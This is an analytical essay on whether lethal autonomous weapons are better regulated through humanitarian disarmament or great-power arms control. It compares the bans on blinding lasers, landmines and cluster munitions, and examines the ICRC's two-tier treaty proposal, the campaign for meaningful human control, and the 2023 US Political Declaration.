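# Autonomous weapons: humanitarian disarmament or great-power arms control?

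## The landmine, cluster munition and blinding laser bans as models

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A few such systems are old. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer (2020) mention terminal defence systems, which have engaged targets by themselves for decades, and the Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area until it finds a target to dive on. They expect that engineers will soon be able to make almost any weapon partly or fully autonomous. Governments have met at the United Nations since 2014 to discuss whether and how to respond, but they disagree about what sort of problem these weapons pose.

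Some favour humanitarian disarmament, which means limiting or banning a weapon because of the harm it does to people, usually through a treaty that does not wait for the major powers. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), credits this movement with the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants autonomous weapons to be next. Its supporters argue that waiting for the United States, Russia and China lets the governments with the most to lose from a ban decide whether there is one, while a treaty among willing states can at least make the weapon disreputable.

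Others see a case for arms control, meaning limits or rules that rival states accept reciprocally to make war between them less likely or less damaging. The rules may be binding or voluntary. Rivals may also settle for confidence-building measures, such as a hotline, which make them less likely to misread each other but don't limit weapons. An arms control treaty achieves little unless the rival major powers join, because a state that gives up a useful weapon while its rival keeps it only weakens itself.

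The argument is taking place in two UN forums. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols, each a binding agreement on one type of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons there since 2017. The General Assembly, whose First Committee deals with disarmament, includes every UN member and votes by majority. No state has a veto there, but the resolutions are not binding.

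### The definition of September 2026

For most of this period the states in the expert group could not agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. As late as February 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that international discussions used no single accepted definition. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted one by consensus, in a report that sets out elements of a possible instrument. Paragraph 25 defines a "lethal autonomous weapon system" as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and must do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

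In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls this wording a mixed success. His first worry is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to an "integrated combination" and then to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. On that reading, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was excluded, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same and merely avoids terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this because in a modern network one sensor may spot a candidate target, a second may confirm it and a launcher somewhere else may fire, and the next attack may use different machines. All of these machines operate together, so the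 components that make up "the weapon" change from one attack to the next, and nobody can list them in advance.

"Capable of" widens the scope again. Under a literal reading, a sensor or data-processing system that could supply data for an autonomous attack might count as part of a weapon, even if it never does so. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, and Sari points out that equipment that is not itself a weapon might now need such a review. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

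In other places the final wording looks narrower than earlier versions. The provisional text of November 2024 covered systems that "identify and/or select" targets, whereas paragraph 25 covers those that identify, select and engage them. A later formula from the chair, quoted in a working paper by Sari (2026), did not mention loss of life. On its face, the new loss-of-life condition excludes systems that can only destroy uncrewed equipment. Rosert and Sauer had argued in 2020 that lethality was never the key issue, because autonomy raises serious questions even without it. In a working paper on the July draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called paragraph 25 workable and principled and urged states not to reduce its scope. Campaigners accepted the result, and Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)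 that the final report fell short of the progress made during the talks but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

Defining autonomous weapons took a long struggle that earlier campaigns had avoided. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, note that the states behind the mine ban agreed to the ban first and to the definition afterwards. They could do so because everyone knew roughly what a landmine was. Horowitz and Macdonald predicted that autonomous weapons would need the definition first because the potential category is so broad, and the expert group's history has supported their prediction.

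### Blinding lasers, 1995

The blinding laser ban, the first of the three, is the one that the major powers helped to make. Militaries had been interested in lasers since the mid-1960s, largely for measuring distances and guiding munitions. Lasers can also destroy an armoured vehicle's optical sensors and its crew's eyes. Governments discussed such weapons at a Red Cross conference in the 1970s, but they classed them as future weapons, and napalm seemed more pressing.

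Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea of banning blinding lasers in 1986. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to refrain from certain "dangerous military activities", including the use of such lasers, which was a straightforward case of arms control. The ICRC then quietly did most of the persuading, convening four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. Their case rested on an injury that is easy to imagine. The blindness is permanent, no prosthesis helps, and soldiers dread it. Human Rights Watch brought the issue some publicity, and France and Sweden secured a place for lasers on the agenda of the CCW's first review conference, which opened in 1995.

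Rosert and Sauer describe how the United States went from opposing a ban on blinding lasers to being a leading supporter, and made agreement easier by adopting a national policy of not using the weapons. States still disagreed about the ban's scope. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device caused it. The United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to blind permanently, so that a state would not be in breach if its laser range-finder injured a soldier by accident. The two sides met behind closed doors, the American version prevailed, and the conference adopted Protocol IV in October 1995. The protocol forbids both using and transferring the weapons. It is the only outright ban that states have negotiated inside the CCW, and they adopted it before armies had brought blinding lasers into general use, although some variants had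 already appeared on battlefields.

The blinding laser protocol shows that consensus can produce a ban, even a preventive one. But the text had to suit the most powerful sceptic, and it did not restrict any other military use of lasers.

### Anti-personnel mines, 1997, and cluster munitions, 2008

Mines were a harder target because armies had used them for more than a century and considered them lawful, defensive and indispensable. Campaigners set out to shift attention from the military use of mines to their victims. They published casualty data from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs, and counted the cost of farmland that nobody could enter. They also circulated studies which found that mines had a negligible effect on the outcome of wars. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and Horowitz and Macdonald report that it had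 grown to 600 organisations in more than 40 countries by 1996.

The campaign against landmines tried the CCW first. The review conference that banned blinding lasers also considered mines, but it could not ban them because it needed consensus and the states that used mines most would not give them up. It instead produced an amended protocol that treated "smart" mines, which were built to disarm themselves, more leniently than "dumb" ones, and campaigners thought the protocol was weak.

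In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a strategy conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he closed it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. The talks that followed took place outside the UN and moved quickly, largely because of their rules. Only states that openly supported a ban had full voting rights. Other states could observe, as the campaigners did. If the voting states could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority was enough, so opponents had no veto to trade for exceptions. China, India and Russia did not take part. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text, but never joined the treaty.

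On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Treaty. Its members agree never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they may attach no reservations. The laser protocol, by contrast, makes an exception for accidents. The rules of the Ottawa negotiations produced a much stronger text, but as a result the states with the largest armies stayed out.

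The ban on cluster munitions came about in the same way. These weapons scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can later kill or injure whoever finds them, so campaigners could present them as a kind of landmine. At the end of the CCW's third review conference, only 25 states backed a declaration proposed by Sweden. Norway still invited governments to negotiate in Oslo, at some risk that few would come. European middle powers came, others followed, and negotiators adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

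### Why the model fits badly

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots grew out of these successes. Several of its founding organisations and some of its leaders had worked on the mine ban. Rosert and Sauer ask whether the same method can work for autonomous weapons. They compare the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons by how campaigners describe the issue, which actors they win over, and which institution they work through.

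They find the three campaigns much alike in the actors involved. By May 2020 the coalition had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, including Human Rights Watch, and the ICRC was moving towards its position. But it was short of governments. Only thirty states supported a ban, Austria alone among EU members, and no country had taken on the role that Canada and Norway had played. That part of the comparison is now out of date. According to the Harvard clinic, the General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, in December 2025 to urge the CCW's parties to finish their discussions "with a view to future negotiations". The campaign is no longer short of governments, though a vote for future negotiations commits them to much less than a ban does.

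Their objections about the issue itself have held up better. Mines and blinding lasers are kinds of object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to nearly any weapon, in degrees, and that an operator may be able to switch on for one task and off for another. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Campaigns stigmatise a weapon by defining clearly what should be banned, which is hard to do for autonomy. Sari's trouble with "operating together", six years later, is the same problem in treaty language.

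Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. Mines take off limbs and lasers blind, while autonomous weapons kill with bullets or blasts, as other weapons do. The laser ban shows that a campaign can win before there are casualties to photograph, but its advocates could at least name the injury. Autonomous weapons do not clearly break international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, either. Campaigners first argued that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, but that argument weakens as the machines improve. Rosert and Sauer think autonomous weapons might one day comply with the law better than remotely operated ones.

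Horowitz and Macdonald emphasize military value most, and it is probably the biggest difference between landmines and autonomous weapons. By the 1990s other technologies were better than mines at guarding borders and slowing troops, except possibly on the Korean peninsula, so major armies could give mines up. An autonomous weapon can react faster than any human operator and keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. Nobody yet knows how useful these abilities will be, which makes governments more reluctant to give them up by treaty.

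Rosert and Sauer do not conclude that regulation is hopeless, and they make three recommendations to the campaign. It should base its case on human dignity rather than on the claim that the weapons are indiscriminate. It should ask for a duty to keep human control over the use of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapons that nobody can define. It should also stay in the CCW and press the parties to vote. They point out that consensus there is a custom, which the convention does not strictly require.

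The second of these addresses the problem of definition, since a duty of human control applies to whatever weapon a commander uses. The third is less convincing because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. A majority could adopt one over Russian or American objections, but it would then have roughly what Ottawa produced, a treaty that the main developers of the weapon ignore.

### Do bans reach the states outside them?

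The campaigners' best reply is that states outside a ban on autonomous weapons might not ignore it. This argument does not depend on how closely autonomous weapons resemble mines. Rosert and Sauer themselves cite research by Adam Bower, who credits the mine ban with a "social power" that leads even states outside it to comply. The United States, for example, refused to join, yet the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* records that it produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also paid for more humanitarian demining than any other country. The effects are larger among members, 94 of which have destroyed a total of more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

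It is unclear how much of the American restraint the treaty caused. If Horowitz and Macdonald are right that mines had lost most of their value to major armies, the United States gave up little by holding back, and armies might not hold back from using a weapon they badly want. The exceptions support this view. The United States stayed out of the treaty because it thought it needed mines in Korea, and it supplied them to Ukraine when Ukraine was fighting a large land war. Russia, also outside the treaty, has used mines extensively in that war, as has Myanmar in its own conflict, according to the Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey.

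Since 2025, the Mine Ban Treaty has faced a harsher test from its own members. Five have filed to leave, each with six months' notice (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

| State | Filed to leave the Mine Ban Treaty | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

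UN News (2025) reported that all five cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, citing national security. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again. A withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war, so Ukraine instead declared the treaty suspended for itself in July 2025. The Landmine Monitor and the Harvard clinic both call this unlawful.

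Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84 per cent of them were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

These departures do not refute Bower's claim outright. Global Rift counts 162 remaining members, and five exits in nearly three decades is a modest number. But it matters which five left, because all of them had joined while Russia was outside the treaty. According to ICDS's *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief from an Estonian defence institute, the Baltic states joined in 2003, 2004 and 2005, Finland in 2012 and Poland later. For years they accepted a rule that their most dangerous neighbour did not, and they abandoned it once they thought they might have to fight that neighbour. An arms-control sceptic would have predicted this,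 and would expect it sooner with autonomous weapons, where the military stakes are higher and Russia is again among the objectors.

The Harvard clinic interviewed fourteen campaigners for its guide, most with experience of several weapons campaigns, about how to work in a period of rearmament and shrinking budgets. They want to keep the humanitarian purpose and the commitment to law, but spend less effort on diplomats in Geneva and New York and more on officials and voters in national capitals, where governments now decide such questions on security grounds. They favour regional meetings, like those that Costa Rica, the Philippines and Trinidad and Tobago have hosted on autonomous weapons. When negotiations stall, they want people to blame the consensus rule or the states that exploit it, rather than the idea of a ban.

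The guide collects the views of advocates and offers no evidence yet that the new tactics work. Its most revealing advice is to argue from national interest. The clinic suggests that regulating arms lowers the risk of escalation, and that a ban protects a country's own soldiers by keeping a terrible weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. This is an arms-control argument, and it holds only if the enemy respects the ban. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty because they had concluded that their enemy would not respect it.

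## The proposed treaty: ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest

The treaty that campaigners now want would require armies to give up less than the mine ban did. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty gave up a whole class of weapon, but the ICRC told governments in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". It wants states to prohibit the most dangerous kinds and restrict the use of the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The Stop Killer Robots campaign asks for much the same, although it demanded a complete ban until 2019.

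### The two prohibitions and the limits

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors find a match for a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who switches it on does not choose the specific target and probably does not know when or where the strike will come. Yet international humanitarian law requires a person to judge whether an attack is lawful. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC reasons that people can make this judgement only before activation, so it treats activation as the start of the attack. The commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it shuts down, would be lawful. The commander can be sure of this only if the range of possible outcomes is small.

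The ICRC would therefore prohibit weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because using one is "tantamount to blind firing". It would also prohibit weapons designed or used to target people directly, since a person's legal status can change after a user activates the weapon and before it strikes.

The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons to limit what could happen when they are used. They could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, and not a hotel where troops are staying. Users would have to limit how long a weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of targets it may attack. They could use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Where that is not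 feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

There are precedents for such limits. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval contact mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons that contain fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each one detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. Such sensor-fused munitions fit the ICRC's own definition of an autonomous weapon, so a humanitarian ban already conditionally exempts one kind of autonomous weapon. The ICRC also points out that its limits follow current practice. Militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, away from civilians and with an operator watching. They would give up future options more than weapons they now depend on, although the ICRC warns that they are loosening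 these constraints.

The word "unpredictable" is the weakest part of the design. When the ICRC first proposed its two prohibitions in 2021, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) to expect a dispute over the word's meaning. The ICRC has not settled it. Its main worry is machine learning that changes how a weapon behaves after activation, but it also lists weapons that simply "incorporate" machine learning as likely to be unpredictable. If the prohibition covers only weapons that keep learning after activation, an army could escape it by freezing the software before launch. A prohibition on any weapon that incorporates machine learning would cover much modern image recognition, and the states developing such weapons would probably refuse to sign.

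### A munition that hunts radars and one that hunts people

Under the ICRC's proposed treaty, an army could, for example, keep a loitering munition like the Harpy, which attacks enemy radars. This is because the user knows what will trigger the strike, and a military radar that is a lawful target at launch will almost certainly still be one an hour later. The army would have to choose a search area without civilians, set a time limit and cap the number of strikes. An operator would watch the munition and call it off if something changed.

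If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer intervene, and the munition would have to rely on its self-destruction mechanism. Letting the munition operate without the link would preserve one of the main military attractions of autonomy. The rule about civilians would restrict armies more. If the enemy parked its radar beside a block of flats, the army could not use the autonomous munition against it and would need a weapon that a person aims. Much modern fighting takes place in towns, so the rule would often apply.

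Suppose the manufacturer gives the same munition a camera and software that looks for people carrying rifles. The ICRC would prohibit this version, even if the software rarely mistook an umbrella for a rifle. A soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Even people disagree about some signals, such as a white flag, which the United States and Canada regard as a request to negotiate and France and Belgium regard as surrender. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be a thief, whom soldiers may not attack as a combatant, or may be helping the enemy, and is then a lawful target while doing so. A swarm of munitions that could not recognise surrender or wounds might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none.

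The ICRC would also rule out a version that targets the pickup trucks enemy soldiers travel in, because fleeing civilians drive trucks of the same shape. A truck is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and the munition's user cannot know in advance who will be inside.

### Where the campaign asks for more

Stop Killer Robots shares both prohibitions in substance, but it would centre the treaty on meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep real control over each use of force. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), the campaign says that users must understand how the weapon works and where they are sending it, must be able to limit where and for how long it operates, and must bear moral and legal responsibility for what it does. The campaign would ban any weapon that does not allow this, including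 one whose type of target or area of operation could change during a mission without human approval. The ICRC agrees that control matters, but told the Secretary-General in its own submission that the principle should guide the treaty even if the text does not state it as a requirement. A treaty written in the ICRC's way would give a commander more definite instructions, because a time limit is easy to check, at least for the army that sets it, while nobody can measure "meaningful" control.

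The two organisations also give different weight to their reasons for protecting people. The ICRC relies mainly on the risk of unlawful killing, although it also has ethical objections. The campaign would ban weapons that target people, even when a human keeps control, because such weapons reduce people to objects. In a March 2026 statement, Stop Killer Robots added that engineers can reduce bias in such systems but cannot eliminate it, so groups that already face discrimination would be in particular danger.

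The campaign is also concerned about the use of autonomous weapons in policing and border control. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch bases its case on international human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war. A protocol to the CCW would be a poor fit for rules on police weapons because the convention deals with armed conflict.

Neither organisation has persuaded the expert group to adopt the ban on targeting people. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published shortly before the group's last session, Stop Killer Robots complained that states had not addressed the ban. The campaign also worried that states' growing focus on compliance with existing law would draw attention away from human control. In its September report, the group did affirm that compliance requires human control and judgement, as Human Rights Watch noted. But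 states would have to add the ban on targeting people, the prohibition that matters most to the campaign, during negotiations, when those that dislike it would have the most reason to resist.

### How an arms-control proposal became a humanitarian one

The first organised group to warn about autonomous weapons asked for arms control. In September 2009 the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. Its *Mission Statement* (2009) called for discussion of "an arms control regime", and a workshop in Berlin the following year voted for a more detailed version. The Berlin participants wanted to prohibit armed autonomous robots, limit the range, payload and number of remotely controlled ones, and keep nuclear weapons off both. They feared that such machines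 would speed up warfare and destabilise relations between states. Both texts mentioned civilians alongside peace and international security. Rival states usually bargain over limits on numbers and range, as they did during the Cold War.

Humanitarian organisations shifted the emphasis to civilian harm. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2011 and asked mainly whether the weapons were inherently indiscriminate, which had been the charge against landmines. Its report *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), written with Harvard's clinic and published in November 2012, concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the requirements of humanitarian law and called for a treaty to prohibit their development, production and use outright. Steve Goose, who directed its arms division, argued for acting early because governments would find the technology harder to give up once they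 had invested in it. Article 36, a British organisation with a record in humanitarian disarmament, reinforced the link to civilian harm and popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013.

Stop Killer Robots formed as a coalition in October 2012, launched publicly in 2013 and now has more than 300 member organisations. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, took the issue to the Human Rights Council and called for a moratorium. Within six months of the campaign's launch, the CCW's parties had agreed to hold talks. The campaign had largely dropped ICRAC's proposals on numbers, range and payload, although these were the ones that directly addressed the military balance.

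The campaign later moved from a simple ban to a mix of bans and restrictions. In *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2016), Human Rights Watch argued that a ban would be clearer, easier to enforce and more stigmatising than regulation, which would let governments acquire the weapons and tempt them to misuse them. But in November 2019 the campaign circulated a plan that combined prohibitions with "positive obligations" on the remaining weapons, which Stop Killer Robots (2020) defended. When the ICRC proposed a similar structure in 2021, Article 36 welcomed it in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The change made agreement more likely, because governments could support a treaty without scrapping their missile defences. It also made the treaty harder to enforce, as Human Rights Watch had warned, because a rival cannot easily see whether an army is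 observing a limit on time or place.

### Regional conferences and the 2026 deadline

Governments outside the major powers took up the two-tier idea at regional and international conferences. In February 2023 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén communiqué, which committed them to work for a binding treaty. West African states issued a similar communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, and the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in September 2023. Austria then invited governments from every region to an April 2024 conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads", as Common Dreams reported. These meetings gave the treaty government sponsors, as Canada and Norway had been for the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. However, most of the participants had no advanced autonomous weapons, so their commitments required them to give up little.

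In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked world leaders to open negotiations and conclude them by 2026, according to UN News. No negotiations had begun by August 2026, when they renewed the appeal in a text that the ICRC published and asked states to start. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines that target people by themselves. The CCW's review conference in November did not agree to negotiate, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that talks would continue until 2028.

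### Can a machine tell a civilian from a soldier?

The campaign's oldest argument is that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Human Rights Watch has added that they cannot judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch (2024) still maintained that machines could not interpret the subtle cues that distinguish a fighter from a civilian.

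In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer expected this argument to weaken as machines improve. They also found it morally troubling, because it implies that killing soldiers by algorithm is acceptable so long as civilians are safe. They feared that a focus on civilians would lead only to restrictions, with autonomous weapons permitted in marked-out "kill boxes" or on the high seas. The ICRC's second tier looks much like that outcome, although the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people goes further.

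The ICRC's version of the argument is harder to rebut than the original because it does not depend only on how often the software misidentifies someone. A commander who activates a weapon at noon cannot know who will be surrendering at two o'clock, however accurate the weapon's camera is. A machine that could reliably recognise surrender when it happened would answer much of this objection. The ICRC doubts that any machine can, because the signs of surrender are too varied to reduce to a target profile, but this is a claim about technology and could turn out to be wrong. If it did, the ICRC could still hold that a human must make the legal judgement, which is closer to an argument about dignity.

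### Is death by algorithm worse than death by shell?

Rosert and Sauer base their own case on human dignity. They argue that when a machine selects and kills a person, it treats the victim as a data point and has no conception of what it means to take a life. This wrong does not depend on whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian, or on how accurate the machine is, so better engineering cannot remove it.

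Critics reply that a soldier is just as dead whether a person or a machine chose the target. An artillery shell does not recognise anyone's humanity either, and the gunner who fires it may never see the people it kills. Rosert and Sauer answer with Asaro's argument that a death without "an intentional and meaningful decision to use violence" is arbitrary and meaningless. They also argue that if a society kills without any of its soldiers having to carry the burden of having killed, its public may lose touch with the norms that restrain war.

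The answer about society is more persuasive than Asaro's. His depends on nobody having made a decision, yet the ICRC insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. If so, an officer who launches a munition that hunts people has made a decision much like that of a gunner who shells a trench, since neither knows exactly who will die. The gunner chooses the place and moment while the officer leaves both to a sensor, but this is a difference of degree.

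The proposed treaty does not follow the dignity argument consistently either. It would let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank or a troop carrier with the crew inside. A supporter can reply that the sensors detect a vehicle and never reduce the crew to a profile, but the crew would probably not consider such a death dignified.

Others object that dignity has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer reply that "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and armies apply them anyway. Even Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist sceptical of relying on dignity, concedes that it could help a campaign because it evokes "a strong visceral response", though this does not make the argument sound. The argument has a further drawback for arms control, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake is unlikely to give up a weapon for the sake of its enemy's dignity.

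### Does existing law already suffice?

Some lawyers think a new treaty is unnecessary. In 2013 Michael Schmitt, and separately Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, argued that the law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons and that whether they are lawful depends on how armies use them. The law forbids indiscriminate weapons and disproportionate attacks whatever the technology, and states must review new weapons before adopting them. Britain took the same position. UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, criticised that position as at odds with UN guidance. Asaro and Bonnie Docherty, who has led much of the work at Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, are among the scholars who want new law.

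The ICRC's own analysis partly supports the sceptics. The ICRC derives most of its proposals from existing rules and accepts that a rigorous legal review should already impose many of the limits. For example, a weapon so unpredictable that using it amounts to blind firing is already unlawful.

The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the existing rules require of these weapons, and that a treaty would give them a common answer. National reviews cannot do this, because each government judges its own weapons and may reach a different conclusion. The ICRC adds that weapons treaties have never been limited to what was already unlawful. States banned anti-personnel mines even though a careful army could sometimes use them legally, because the harm they did over many wars outweighed their usefulness.

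Human Rights Watch also argues that existing law leaves an accountability gap. A commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is guilty of a crime, but if the weapon kills them in a way that nobody could foresee, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may all escape liability. The gap would be narrower if courts accepted the ICRC's view that a commander may not launch a weapon with unpredictable effects. No treaty states this rule explicitly, which is probably the best argument for writing one. Such a treaty would most help states that want to obey the law but are unsure what it requires, and would do little about states that knowingly break it.

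### Support from scientists and the public

In 2015 more than 3,000 specialists in AI and robotics signed a letter against autonomous weapons, saying they had "no interest in building AI weapons". More than a hundred founders of technology companies sent the UN a similar warning in 2017. The next year researchers and companies, including Google DeepMind, pledged not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Guterres and Spoljaric appealed to this tradition in August 2026 when they said that engineers working on the systems had raised the alarm themselves. The pledges bind only those who signed them, so an arms manufacturer can hire others.

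Polls have also found majority opposition to autonomous weapons. In Ipsos surveys released in 2019 and 2020, more than three in five people opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021). Human Rights Watch (2019) cited a poll in ten European countries in which three-quarters wanted their governments to work towards a ban. Rosert and Sauer cite lower opposition in the United States (55 per cent in 2013) and a 2018 German survey in which 71 per cent opposed handing control of weapons to AI. All of these polls predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has made drones a familiar part of war.

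Campaigners have a legal reason to care about such figures. The Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases that no treaty covers. But in a survey experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the landmine comparison, found that Americans were less opposed to autonomous weapons when he described them as militarily useful. Opposition that depends on how useful the weapons seem is weak evidence of a settled public conscience, and a government that wants the weapons will emphasize their usefulness.

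## The alternative: voluntary norms, confidence-building and arms control

Governments and scholars who doubt the campaigners' approach disagree about what to do instead. Russia wants no new rules. In 2019 it told the expert group that "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms" could deal with any concerns, as Sauer recorded in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021). The United States under President Biden preferred voluntary norms, which are not legally binding. Some security scholars want rivals to limit the weapons reciprocally, and a few of them, including Sauer and ICRAC's co-founder Jürgen Altmann, want those limits in a binding treaty. Altmann and Sauer's position is close to the campaigners', but one of their main reasons for it is fear of an unintended war.

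### The American declaration of 2023

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. It covers all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks go through each of its ten measures in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Under these measures, states should review whether their systems are lawful and have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones. They should give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They should also train users to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation without thinking.

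The declaration bans nothing and creates no legal obligations. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they apply the measures, but they cannot check on one another. The auditing measure concerns only a state's own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks explain that it gives outsiders no right to inspect. These are sensible rules for a defence ministry to impose on itself, but they give a rival little reason to feel safer.

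By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Wang, writing in the South China Morning Post, put the number at 45 later that month, and DefenseScoop reported that the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said in October 2024 that it was close to 60. Many American allies in Europe and Asia joined, but the declaration is hardly arms control, because China and Russia did not.

A government could support the declaration and still want a treaty. Austria agreed in March 2024 to help chair the declaration's working groups (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024), and the next month it hosted the Vienna conference for supporters of new law.

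The working groups did not last long, because the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. That autumn the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Washington objected to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had never been legally bound, so it could change its position without withdrawing from an agreement.

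### Appropriate human judgment and meaningful human control

The declaration borrows heavily from American policy, above all Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some defensive systems, such as those protecting a base or ship from a sudden missile attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment.

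Suppose an army wants to send thirty drones to hunt for enemy artillery for six hours. If they find no guns in one valley, their software moves the search to the next. If they find none there either, they may attack supply trucks instead. The commander approves this plan before launch, but nobody supervises the drones after that.

Stop Killer Robots would forbid this mission because the area and the type of target can change without a person's approval. Under the directive, officials could allow it. If the drones cannot finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, they must stop or ask an operator, but the commander intended both valleys and accepted the trucks. Officials would still have to decide whether judgment before launch was "appropriate", a term the directive does not define. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), Sauer pointed out that officials might decide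 that the appropriate level of human judgment in some circumstances is none.

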